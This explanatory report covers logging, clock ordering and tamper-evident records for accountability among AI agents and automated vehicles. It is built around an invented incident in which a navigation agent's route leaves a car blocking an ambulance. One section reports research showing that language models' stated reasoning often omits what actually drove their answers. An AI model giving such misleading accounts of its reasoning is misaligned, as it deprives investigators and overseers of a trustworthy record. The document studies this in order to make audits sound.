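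The new regulation's recorder saves more of the scene. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, reports in *ADS* (2026) that the experts who drafted the recording rules agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A few months before the vote, the experts had still not settled what a crash recorder should do in an automated vehicle. They had put off the decision because the recorder's job overlaps with that of the DSSAD, according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Camera images would show an investigator the junction and perhaps the ambulance, but not that another company's agent had chosen the street.

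In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. In 2022 they and colleagues published a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The draft covers sensors, actuators (the parts that move) and control decisions. It is closer to the field list than any car recorder is, because it connects what the robot sensed with what it decided and did.

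However, an ethical black box covers only one robot. In car 417, it would record the route the car received and the decision to stop, but not the navigation agent's reasons for the route or the fact that the assistance desk had more calls than staff. Aircraft flight recorders have the same limit, so investigators also use radar and air traffic control recordings. A city would need equivalents for its own agents.

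### What the logging standards and drafts require

The ISO/IEC and CEN drafts apply to AI systems of any kind. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that CEN was consulting on its own text, so neither was finished. CEN's text refers to the ISO/IEC one and adds what European law requires of high-risk systems.

In ISO/IEC's November 2025 draft, a log entry can have a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Operation, automated monitoring or human oversight can trigger an entry, for example in response to outlier inputs, possible attacks, gradual drift in the model's behaviour or users' requests. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what the draft makes compulsory. Much of the list is about errors: their codes and severity,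 the failed operation, retry attempts, fallbacks, and who was notified. Entries also need times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

The emphasis on errors suits a faulty program better than an incident like the one at the junction, where every program could have run as its designers intended without producing an error code. ISO/IEC names interacting AI systems as a possible source of log data and mentions one system handing a decision to another. But it requires links between events only where they are needed to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible, and each organisation judges this for its own system.

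CEN's definition of traceability has a similar limit. For the European AI Act's logging rules, CEN defines traceability as the ability of an authority or provider to verify from the logs that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A navigation agent could meet that definition while sending a car down a closed street. The definition covers only whether one product conformed, but the ambulance service wants to know how several products together caused a delay.

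Sharif's draft, revised in August 2026, is far more specific and was written for agents. Every entry must record the agent instance, its software version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and whether the entry was made before or after the action. Optional fields identify the model and record any human override, including what the agent would otherwise have done. The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a person or higher system, errors, and changes in the agent's state, such as a pause.

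The format has several gaps when used on a street. It defines an agent as software that uses a language model, which excludes many signal controllers. It has no entry type for physical effects, or for messages from another agent that are neither tool responses nor delegated tasks. An escalation entry records who was asked and how urgent the matter was, but has no field for when that person opened the request. The format also stores inputs, outputs and tool parameters only as fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the data. An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a route supplied later is the original, but cannot read the route from it, so the organisation has to keep the route elsewhere and the investigator has to obtain it.

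(Sharif also says that the format supports both of the standards above. But he describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and CEN's draft as one on transparency, when both are about logging, so this claim deserves little weight.)

Another Internet-Draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), would fill part of the gap on messages. It proposes a format for recording the messages that language-model agents exchange with people and other agents. The format would suit a negotiation between two programs, but not cars that affect each other only by sharing a road.

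Compared field by field, the schemes look like this:

| Field | Crash recorder | UN No. 157 recorder | Ethical black box | ISO/IEC and CEN drafts | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | No | No | No | User identifier at most | Delegations and their limits |
| Inputs | No | No | Sensor readings | Sensor and other input data | Fingerprints only |
| Commands | Pedal use | Changes of mode, emergency manoeuvres | Control decisions | Outputs and decisions | Type of action, with values as fingerprints |
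| Physical effects | Speed and impact | Collisions | Sensors and actuators | If designers select them | No |
| Other agents | No | No | Only as the robot senses them | Possible source of data | Delegations and tool responses |
| People's part | Pedals and seat belts | Driver takeovers | Not the staff who supervise | Interventions and overrides | Escalations and overrides |
| Missed duties | No | Indirectly, through a fallback stop | No | Yes, in CEN's definition of an event | Timeouts only |

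A city could combine the schemes, for example by using a vehicle recorder for effects and Sharif's format for delegations. The junction case would still need an entry for a public notice that an agent received from a stranger, and a common identifier to connect that notice with a particular trip.

### Measuring whether a log is good enough

Nian and colleagues offer a way to score a log, with separate measures for each of five parts of an auditor's conclusion: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The right-hand column below applies these measures to a hypothetical log kept by the fleet operator. Eight actions mattered in that incident: the car requested a route, accepted it, stopped and called for assistance; the assistance system queued the call; an assistant opened it and sent guidance; and the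 car moved off.

| Dimension | Measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions with any entry; average share of the necessary fields in those entries | The log lacks the queueing and the opening: 6 of 8, or 75%. Four entries have all five necessary fields and two have two: 80% |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases that the log reveals; total length of the missing ones | It reveals driving, assistance and clearing, but not the wait for a person: 3 of 4, with 4 minutes missing |
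| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the log can decide; delay before a breach can be detected | 3 of 5 rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of chain recovered | 4 of 8 actions |
| Evidence integrity | Protection on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (signed entries); time needed to verify it | Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries |

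A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on the main measures and keeps missing phases below a chosen limit. Detection delay, average chain length and verification time describe how laborious an audit would be, but do not affect whether the system counts as auditable.

Using two measures for most dimensions exposes logs that would score too well on one measure alone. A log can include every action, and so score 100% for coverage, even if each entry records only that the agent called a tool. That log would score close to zero on the share of necessary fields. Similarly, a log that shows 90% of the phases may be missing anywhere from one step to a thousand.

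An average can still be high when an important entry is missing. The invented log lacks only one action in eight, the opening of the call, but that entry would show whether the desk or the assistant was slow. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. A city would be safer listing the rules that matter most and requiring the log to record enough to show whether each one was followed.

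The measures also have a practical limit. Calculating the share of actions that a log contains requires knowing every action that took place, and nobody knows that after a real incident. The scores are therefore most useful in rehearsals. For example, a fleet operator could stage a blocked junction, have observers write down what happened, and compare the log with their notes.

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they built. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which they treat as indirect evidence that the projects also lack good audit trails. That inference is a stretch, and the count may be inflated, because their software classed 615 of 680 findings on a different agent platform as likely false alarms.

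The second tool, Aegis, checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed entry. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median check took 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% took less than about 23, which is negligible next to the one to 30 seconds a language model takes to respond. A car at 50 km/h travels about 12 centimetres in 8.3 milliseconds. A route request can easily wait that long, but emergency braking should go ahead while the recorder writes its entry in parallel. Aegis logs which agent made the call but not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

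The third tool is meant to identify which agent was responsible after the logs are gone. It embeds a hidden statistical pattern in each agent's text, so an auditor with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When the experimenters removed every agent's identity, a separate measure of attribution to agents fell to 21–24%, which is higher than the 0–4% for other methods but too low to support a finding of blame. The pattern must also be in place beforehand, and the technique works only on generated text, so it could not recover a car's decision to brake.

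These results show that parts of the scheme are feasible, but nobody has yet measured all five dimensions on one working system and used them to reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues also concede that machines with physical effects may need more dimensions. Recording commands and effects separately is a good candidate, since none of the five covers whether the logged action matches what a sensor observed.

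### Whether to keep a language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they act. If the navigation agent runs on such a model, its log might contain a sentence like "the closure is advisory, so the direct route is acceptable". This may not be the actual reason the agent chose the route.

A language model can give a fluent explanation that omits what decided its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in questions and examined the cases where a model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned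 the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Later models may differ.

So an investigator should not take the stated reasoning as proof of the cause, though it may still be a useful lead. If the text mentions the closure, the notice almost certainly reached the model, whether or not it affected the choice. The remark about advice also suggests rerunning the agent with a closure marked as compulsory to see if the route changes. If the text doesn't mention the closure, that is much weaker evidence that the notice didn't reach the model, because the model may have used the notice without mentioning it. The log of inputs is a better record of whether the model received it.

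Keeping the model's written reasoning also has drawbacks. The text may contain personal data, and it takes up far more space than a list of actions. If companies expect courts to read it, they may train their models to write reasoning that sounds careful, which would make it less informative. Kühlewind and Birkholz include reasoning in their records only where the model exposes it, and some providers show their customers just a summary.

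Sharif's compromise is an optional fingerprint of the reasoning. This protects against later changes, but is useless if nobody keeps the text. It is better to store the text apart from the main log, with tighter access and a shorter retention period, and to extend that period when there is an incident. The log should label the text as model output and keep it out of the field that records which rule the agent applied.

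### How much all this takes to store

Suppose that a city has 5,000 agents, that each logs 10 events a second, and that an event takes 500 bytes. These inputs are invented, but the arithmetic shows the scale:

- 5,000 × 10 × 500 bytes = 25 megabytes a second
- 25 megabytes × 86,400 seconds = about 2.2 terabytes a day
- 2.16 terabytes × 183 days = about 395 terabytes over six months

One copy of six months of records would fit on twenty 20-terabyte hard drives, which a city and its fleets can afford. The total depends heavily on event size. A tool call in Sharif's format takes nearly 600 bytes with only the compulsory fields, and writing one entry before the action and another after it doubles the number of entries. If every event reached the format's recommended maximum of 64 kilobytes, the six-month total would be about 50,000 terabytes.

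Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Under CEN's draft, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. An ambulance patient's injury may take more than six months to become clear.

Raw sensor data would take up far more space than the event log. If all 5,000 agents were cars with ten cameras each, and each camera produced one megabyte of compressed video a second (these figures are also invented), the fleet would generate 50 gigabytes a second, or about 4,300 terabytes a day. That is 2,000 times as much as the event log, before counting radar or laser scanners.

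Vehicles therefore use *triggered recording*. The car keeps overwriting a short stretch of recent data and saves it permanently only when an event such as a collision triggers it. If the recording covered the seven seconds before the trigger and the seven seconds after it, each of the cars above would save 140 megabytes per event. Even if every car had ten events a day, the fleet would store only 7 terabytes a day.

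The saving depends on choosing the right trigger. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a submission from the vehicle manufacturers' and parts suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that several triggers used in lorries and buses are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden braking, for example, happens so often that storing the data each time over several months would be impractical. The industry has an interest in storing less, but a trigger that is too sensitive does fill the memory with ordinary driving, and one that is not sensitive enough misses incidents.

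At the junction, a collision trigger would not have fired. A trigger for an unplanned stop would have, but the seven seconds before the stop would not include the route request, which could have come minutes earlier, and the seven seconds after it would capture little of the six minutes during which the car blocked the ambulance. Fixed windows suit crashes because the causes of a crash usually occur shortly before the impact. When several agents interact, the decisive message may come much earlier and from a machine that detected nothing unusual.

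It is better to keep the small event log all the time and use triggers only for video and other bulky data. ISO/IEC's draft also allows the level of detail to vary, for example by logging more often during a cyberattack, and a fleet could do the same during a power cut. One agent's trigger could also make others save their data. For instance, the ambulance's request for a clear route could make every car and signal along it keep the last 15 minutes of detailed data. The navigation company's agent is not on the route and would not get the message, so the fleet operator would have to forward it and have a contract that requires the company to act on it.

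## Putting events from different machines in order

Once the organisations at the junction have saved their logs, an investigator will want to merge them and sort the entries by time. In the junction case, that gives the wrong order. The city's log has the closure notice going out at 12:00:05.200, and the navigation company's log has the route going out at 12:00:05.050, so the route seems to have gone first. But the navigation company's clock was 300 milliseconds (ms) slow. It really sent the route at 12:00:05.350, which was 150 ms after the city sent the notice. (These times, like the others given below for the junction, are invented.)

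Errors of this size matter on a road. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 13.9 metres in a second, so a 300 ms error misplaces it by about 4.2 metres, roughly the length of a car.

### Why timestamps disagree

Most computer clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and no two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate. Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the paper behind much of this subject, puts the error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million, or 86 ms a day. The clocks in ordinary computers are often less accurate. One that runs slow by 20 parts in a million loses 300 ms in just over four hours. Computers therefore correct their clocks over a network, but a power cut can interrupt the corrections while a computer keeps running on battery.

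Even with a perfect clock, a timestamp can be misleading if a busy program writes the entry some time after the event. Messages also take time to travel, and two messages may arrive in the reverse of the order they were sent. If a central server sorts entries by arrival time, an effect can be listed before its cause.

### Synchronising clocks and logging their errors

There are three common ways to synchronise clocks. The figures for the two network protocols come from the University of Delaware's *IEEE 1588 Precision Time Protocol (PTP)*. The satellite figure comes from the U.S. Navy and holds 95% of the time.

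| Method | Where the machine gets the time | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Time Protocol (NTP) | A time server, often across the internet | Tens of milliseconds over long distances; a few microseconds on the best servers | Network delays vary |
| Precision Time Protocol (PTP) | A reference clock, usually on a local network | About 100 nanoseconds | Needs dedicated clock hardware |
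| Satellite time | GPS or a similar system | Within 40 nanoseconds | Buildings and jammers block the signal, and attackers can imitate it |

NTP is good enough for most questions about vehicles, since a car at 50 km/h moves only 70 centimetres in 50 ms. Programs that exchange thousands of messages a second need more accurate timing. The equipment for this is already used in mobile phone base stations, which take their time from satellites or from protocols such as PTP, according to the Japanese internet company IIJ (2026).

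Satellite time can be wrong even without an attack. GPS keeps its own time, currently 18 seconds ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the satellites broadcast the correction. A logger that doesn't apply it will be 18 seconds ahead of UTC. *GPS Performance*, a US government notice, reports that in January 2016 several satellites broadcast anomalous correction data for several hours.

So each log needs an estimate of its clock's error, which NTP can supply. Suppose the navigation company's computer sends a request to a time server when its own clock reads 0 ms. The server's clock reads 320 ms when the request arrives and 321 ms when the reply leaves, and the computer's clock reads 41 ms when the reply arrives. By these readings, the request took 320 ms and the reply took minus 280 ms. A travel time can't be negative, so the clocks must disagree.

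- Estimated error of the computer's clock: (320 − (−280)) ÷ 2 = 300 ms slow
- Total travel time of the two messages: 320 + (−280) = 40 ms

The estimate assumes that the messages took equally long. One of them could have taken the whole 40 ms, so the true error could be anywhere between 280 and 320 ms. The company should log both the estimate and this margin, along with the time source and when the clock was last corrected. It should also leave the old timestamps unchanged and record any correction separately, so that someone else can check the arithmetic. Financial regulators already set limits on the error of traders' clocks.

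With those entries, the investigator can place the route between 12:00:05.330 and 12:00:05.370. If the city's clock was accurate to within 10 ms, the notice went out by 12:00:05.210, before the route. If the margin on the navigation company's clock had been 200 ms, the two ranges would have overlapped and the clocks could not have shown which came first.

This looks bad for the navigation company, but it only shows when the city *sent* the notice. To show that the notice had not arrived when the route left, the company needs a delivery receipt, an entry that its agent writes when a notice comes in. If the receipt is stamped 12:00:05.130 on the slow clock (12:00:05.430 in true time), the notice arrived 80 ms after the route left. The clock's error doesn't affect this conclusion, because the same clock timed both events. A running number on each entry would show the order even if someone had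 reset the clock between them.

### Ordering events without clocks

Lamport's paper gives a general form of this reasoning. One event *happened before* another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Both took place in the same process, such as one running program, and the first came earlier.
- One was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from one to the other.

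This relation is the causal order, the order in which events could have influenced one another. Two events are *concurrent* if no chain connects them in either direction, whatever their clock times. The city's notice and the navigation company's route were concurrent, even though one left 150 ms before the other.

Agents can keep track of causal order with counters. In a *Lamport clock*, each agent has one counter and follows three rules:

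1. Add one to the counter at every event.
2. Attach the new value to every message sent.
3. On receiving a message, take the larger of the agent's own value and the attached one, and add one to that.

A cause then always has a lower number than its effect. However, Schwarz and Mattern (1992) stress in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations* that the reverse doesn't hold. An event with a lower number may be unrelated to one with a higher number, so Lamport clocks cannot prove that two events were independent.

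A *vector clock* can. Each agent keeps a list with one counter for every agent, all starting at zero:

1. At every event, the agent adds one to its own counter.
2. It attaches the whole updated list to every message it sends.
3. On receiving a message, it adds one to its own counter, then compares the two lists position by position and keeps the larger number each time.

The table shows both methods applied to the junction. The positions in each vector stand for the city's signal controller, the navigation agent and the car.

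| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| City sends the closure notice | 1 | [1, 0, 0] |
| Car requests a route | 1 | [0, 0, 1] |
| Navigation agent receives the request | 2 | [0, 1, 1] |
| Navigation agent sends the route | 3 | [0, 2, 1] |
| Car receives the route | 4 | [0, 2, 2] |
| Navigation agent receives the notice | 4 | [1, 3, 1] |
| Car stops at the junction | 5 | [0, 2, 3] |

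One event happened before another exactly when every number in its vector is lower than or equal to the number in the same position of the other vector, and at least one is lower. The request, [0, 0, 1], therefore happened before the route, [0, 2, 1]. The notice, [1, 0, 0], has a higher number than the route in the city's position and lower numbers in the other two, so the two events were concurrent. Their Lamport numbers, 1 and 3, might have misled someone into thinking that the notice influenced the route.

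The city's entry in the route's vector is zero, which means that no message from the city had reached the agent, even indirectly. This supports the navigation company's account. If the entry had been 1, the notice would have arrived in time, though the agent might still have ignored it.

The same table also shows that the navigation agent never sent the car a correction after the notice arrived, because the car's vector still has a zero in the city's position when the car stops. If the car took three minutes to reach the closed street, the company's timing defence covers the original route but not the failure to correct it during those three minutes.

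Vector clocks add more data to each message as the number of agents grows. For the invented city of 5,000 agents, with four bytes per counter, each message would carry 20 kilobytes of counters, or 40 times the 500-byte event assumed earlier. Schwarz and Mattern describe a method that sends only the counters that have changed since the last message to the same recipient, but it requires messages to arrive in the order sent. Vector clocks also work only if every agent along the way takes part, which nobody can enforce in an open setting.

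### Identifiers that travel with a request

Commercial software usually traces requests by passing an identifier from one service to the next. The W3C web standard *Trace Context* (2021) puts this identifier in a short header with a version number, a trace ID, a parent ID and some flags. The trace ID stays the same for the whole operation, but each participating service replaces the parent ID with one for its own current step before it calls the next service.

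Suppose the fleet's dispatch system starts a trace when a passenger books a trip. The car's route request carries the same trace ID to the navigation company, whose agent passes it to a map service. An investigator can later collect every entry with that ID and use the parent IDs to work out which call led to which. Since a call must come before the work it triggers, these links also give a partial order without any clocks. They don't order two calls that the same service made in parallel.

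OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats for such records, has extended them to AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans, which are records of single steps in a trace, for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and using a tool. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.41 separates calls to a remote agent from calls inside the same program. This helps investigators because a remote call may mark the point where the trace should continue in another organisation's logs. However, the conventions were still under development in spring 2026, and some useful fields are not guaranteed. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording a conversation's identifier when it is readily available to the software.

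If the navigation company drops the trace ID, the map service receives a request without one and creates a new ID. The investigator then has two traces, and nothing in the second shows that it belongs to the trip. Matching them by time and content might work when there are few requests, but not if the company answered hundreds of similar ones in the same second. W3C allows services to restart a trace for privacy, but wants them to do so as little as possible. A company that restarts a trace can preserve the connection by logging the old ID next to the new one.

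Traces also have gaps because many services record only a sample of requests to save money. The header can include a flag that marks the request for recording, but the next service may not record it. Anyone can copy a trace ID into a false message, so the ID does not prove who sent the message unless the message also has a signature.

Even an intact trace ID would not connect the closure to the trip. W3C defines a trace as the events triggered by a single operation. A passenger's booking triggered the trip and an ambulance's request triggered the closure, so the two belong to separate traces that meet only inside the navigation agent.

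### Messages that cite other messages

The navigation agent could connect the two traces by citing the messages it acted on. Each message has its own identifier, and the route lists the identifiers of the car's request and the latest closure notice the agent had received. Schwarz and Mattern describe a similar method by Fowler and Zwaenepoel, in which each message carries a single event number instead of a full vector, and each agent keeps the latest number it received from every other agent. An investigator can later follow these numbers backwards to rebuild the full vectors. The calculation may be too slow for agents to do while they work, but that hardly matters in an investigation.

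If the identifier is a fingerprint of the message, citing it is good evidence that the sender had the message or at least its fingerprint. A missing citation is much weaker evidence that the sender lacked the message, because the agent may have received the notice and left it out. The fleet operator's contract could therefore require every route to cite the version of the closure feed that the agent last logged. If the closure was version 312 and the route cited version 311, the company would be committed to the claim that its agent had not yet received the closure, which the investigator could check against the delivery receipt.

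The methods fail in different ways when an organisation leaves them out:

| Record | What it can prove, if genuine | What remains uncertain | If one organisation drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp with a known error | Which event came first, if the ranges do not overlap | Whether one influenced the other | Only its messages help to place its events |
| Lamport clock | That an event did not influence one with an equal or lower number | Whether it influenced one with a higher number | An effect can get a lower number than its cause |
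| Vector clock | Whether a chain of messages connected two events | Whether an agent used what it received | Connected events can look independent |
| Trace ID | Which calls belong to one operation | Influence from other operations | One operation looks like two |
| Message citation | That the sender knew of the cited message | What else the sender had received | The trail stops there |

The failure of a vector clock is the most dangerous of these for an investigator. If a server at the navigation company received the notice and passed it to the routing agent without the counters, the route's vector would still contain the zero that supports the company's defence. A city should not accept that zero without the delivery receipt, and should preferably have its own copy.

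### Influence that leaves no message

All of these methods except timestamps depend on recorded messages. Lamport gives the example of a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another computer. The second request may get the lower number because the computers have no record of the call.

Such unrecorded influence is common in traffic. If one car brakes and the car behind brakes half a second later, a vector clock would class the two events as concurrent. Lamport's two remedies for his telephone case both have equivalents here. People can add the missing connection to the records or use physical clocks accurate enough to show the real order. For the two cars, the combined clock error must be smaller than the time the second car needs to detect the first car's braking and react. If that takes 300 ms, a combined error of 50 ms is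 acceptable.

The following car can add the missing connection by logging what its sensors detected, much as it would log a message. An entry such as "vehicle ahead slowing", written before the brake command, shows that the car had the information when it braked. The investigator can then compare the distance and speed in that entry with the front car's log. If the front car is old or has no recorder, a roadside camera might show it slowing.

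The investigator still has to infer why the second car braked, because both cars may have braked for the same pedestrian. They have to check what else the second car's sensors detected and whether any of it would have made the car brake anyway.

The ambulance's delay is also a physical effect. The ambulance's position record would show it stopping, and the car's rear camera would show it waiting for six minutes. Neither would show whether the ambulance could have got past another way.

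## Making forged, altered or missing records detectable

The delivery receipt that would clear the navigation company comes from the company's own log, and someone with access to that log could have written the receipt a week after the incident. The fleet operator also keeps the only full record of what its assistance desk did. In both cases, the party that keeps the log may be at fault. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that the organisations may also be competitors, with reasons not to share what they know.

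No technique can stop a company from editing files on its own computers, but a log can be *tamper-evident*, meaning that others can detect an alteration or deletion. This is achieved by giving other people small commitments about the log before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

### Signatures and hash chains

If car 417 signs each log entry with its private key, an outsider who changes an entry will make its signature invalid. This does little to protect against the fleet operator, which may control the key and could then sign an altered entry. Signing entries separately also doesn't reveal deletions, because the remaining entries still have valid signatures.

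A *hash chain* links the entries together through their fingerprints, or hashes. With the common SHA-256 function, a hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

- Hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- Hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)
- Hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

A change to entry 1 therefore changes all three hashes. The operator could still quickly recalculate the whole chain, so the chain is useful only if someone else already has one of the hashes. Suppose the car sends the city a signed statement giving the hash of entry 5,042. Because that hash depends on everything before it, the statement commits the operator to all 5,042 entries, although the city has read none of them.

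Nian and colleagues put hash chains at level 2 of their integrity scale and signed entries at level 3. They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident records. Level 3 is meant to let a third party verify a log without relying on the system that produced it. This works against intruders, but an operator that still has the signing key can sign a complete replacement log, which will pass the same check unless somebody kept a hash of the original.

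### Merkle trees

To check an old entry against the latest hash in a chain, an investigator has to work through every later entry. A *Merkle tree* makes this check much shorter. For a log of four entries, the computer hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then hashes those two results into a single *root*. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log-keeper supplies an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The investigator hashes entry 3, combines it with the supplied hashes, and checks whether the result matches the root.

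Each further hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover, so the proofs stay small:

- 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes
- 20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The hypothetical city of 5,000 agents, which produces 50,000 events a second, would log a million entries in 20 seconds. Proving that one entry is among a day's 4.3 billion would take 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

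A *consistency proof* shows that a log has gained entries without any change to the earlier ones. Suppose the city kept the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The log-keeper supplies one hash that covers entries 5 to 7, and the city combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If someone has altered entry 2, no hash will produce the new root. Most proofs need more than one hash, but Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162* gives a limit for its version of these trees that works out at 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a million entries.

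The log-keeper signs each new root and publishes it. Until then, it can rewrite entries added since the last root without being detected, so longer intervals between roots leave more time for tampering. If a fleet operator published one root a day, it would have hours to alter the records after a bad incident.

### Different histories for different people

A dishonest log-keeper can also maintain two trees. The fleet operator might show its insurer a log that contains the call for assistance and show the city one that doesn't. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier roots, and every proof would pass. Engineers call this *equivocation* or a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that the auditing in their specification cannot detect it, so people must treat the log as a trusted third party unless they have another way to compare what they have seen.

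The insurer and the city can check whether the operator gave them different versions of the log by comparing the signed roots they hold. If the roots differ for a log of the same size, the operator's signature on both proves that it did. However, the insurer and the city may never think to compare them.

*Witnesses* make this comparison for them. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness receives each new root with a consistency proof, checks it against the last root it accepted, and adds its own signature only if the two are consistent. The witness does not check whether the entries are true and does not need to see them, so a competitor could serve as a witness without learning where a fleet's passengers go.

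People who rely on the log then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If 10 of 15 witnesses must sign, any two groups of signers have at least five members in common, so a log-keeper with two histories would need at least five witnesses willing to sign both. If only eight had to sign, one corrupt witness could be enough. However, the stricter rule stops working when more than five witnesses are offline, which matters if a city wants its log to keep working during a power cut.

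These sums assume independent witnesses. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world run 15 purpose-built witness devices, but a single team is behind the network, and transparency.dev wants more organisations to join. Messaging apps have a similar problem. WhatsApp keeps a log of its users' public keys so that nobody can quietly substitute a false one, and *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes how the internet company Cloudflare audits that log from outside. In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) object that such arrangements make everyone depend on a few auditors. They propose that the apps compare their views of the log through users' existing conversations.

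In a city, the ambulance service, the traffic department, the fleets and their insurers are natural candidates for witnesses because they have different interests. Tulpa's *Witness Service*, the documentation of a small software project, describes such a witness for software agents, which receives hashes and some details about each event, but not the messages.

### PeerReview

Published roots protect a log after someone has written in it. They don't ensure that a company logs the messages it receives. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that makes both parties to a message commit to it:

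1. The sender writes the message in its own hash-chained log and sends it with a signed statement of the entry's number and hash.
2. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message, and returns an acknowledgement with a signed number and hash from its own log. Each party now has evidence that the other logged the message.
3. Both parties forward these statements to each other's witnesses, which are other participants in the system. A witness regularly demands the stretch of log between the lowest and highest numbers it has received, and checks that all the signed hashes belong to one chain. A participant with two versions of its log cannot produce such a stretch.
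4. The witness runs a reference copy of the participant's software on the logged inputs, and compares the results with the logged outputs.

Participants then *expose* another participant when they have proof against it, such as a broken chain or an output that the software would not have produced. If a participant does not answer, they only *suspect* it until it does, because a slow network looks the same as a refusal.

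If a fault affects an honest participant, even indirectly, the honest participants will eventually either expose the culprit or an accomplice, or keep suspecting one of them indefinitely. They will never expose an honest participant or suspect one indefinitely. These guarantees hold only if, for every participant, either it or at least one of its witnesses is honest, messages eventually arrive, and the software always produces the same output from the same starting state and inputs. The guarantees don't limit how long detection may take.

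Haeberlen and colleagues tried PeerReview on file servers, a video-streaming network and an email service that ran on its users' own computers. The costs, on the hardware of the time, were as follows:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay | About 1.5 milliseconds for each request and reply, mostly for signatures |
| Capacity of a file server | Fell to about a third with two witnesses per server, because each server also had to check others |
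| Network traffic in the email service | Rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second per participant with five witnesses |
| Storage in the email service | 14.4 megabytes an hour per participant |

The servers recovered almost all of their capacity during short bursts of work if they postponed the checks until they were less busy. Size limited the system more: if up to a tenth of the participants might be faulty, the full guarantee would limit the email service to about 130 participants. Allowing one-in-a-million risks of a useless set of witnesses or an undetected fault would let it grow to over 10,000, though that figure is an extrapolation. The invented city, with 5,000 agents, would need this weaker guarantee.

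The fourth step, the replay, would be difficult on a street. The navigation company would have to give others a working copy of its routing software, and an agent that runs on a language model may answer the same question differently each time unless the log includes every random choice. Haeberlen and colleagues say users can keep the secure record and replace the replay with another check, such as a court's inspection of the records from a disputed electronic election. A city could take the first three steps and leave the fourth to human investigators.

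It would also have to make sure that the witnesses do their work. In *FullReview*, Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014) criticised PeerReview for not coping with selfish participants, who save effort at the others' expense. A fleet has little to gain from checking a rival's log every ten seconds, so its operating permit would have to require the checks.

### A system that already works at scale

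The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. McPherrin (2025) explains in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that a certificate authority could once issue a false certificate for use against a few people, and nobody else might ever find out. Since 2013, authorities have submitted their certificates to public logs. A log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate, and most browsers now reject certificates without these timestamps. Website owners can monitor the logs for certificates they never requested.

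Over a dozen log services were running in 2025, most of them operated by certificate authorities. In the original design, a log could accept a certificate and add it to the tree later. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate could be in use for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone could audit it. A newer design, which the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt tested for a year, removes this gap because the log adds the certificate before it returns the timestamp. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*), and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now describes them in the past tense.

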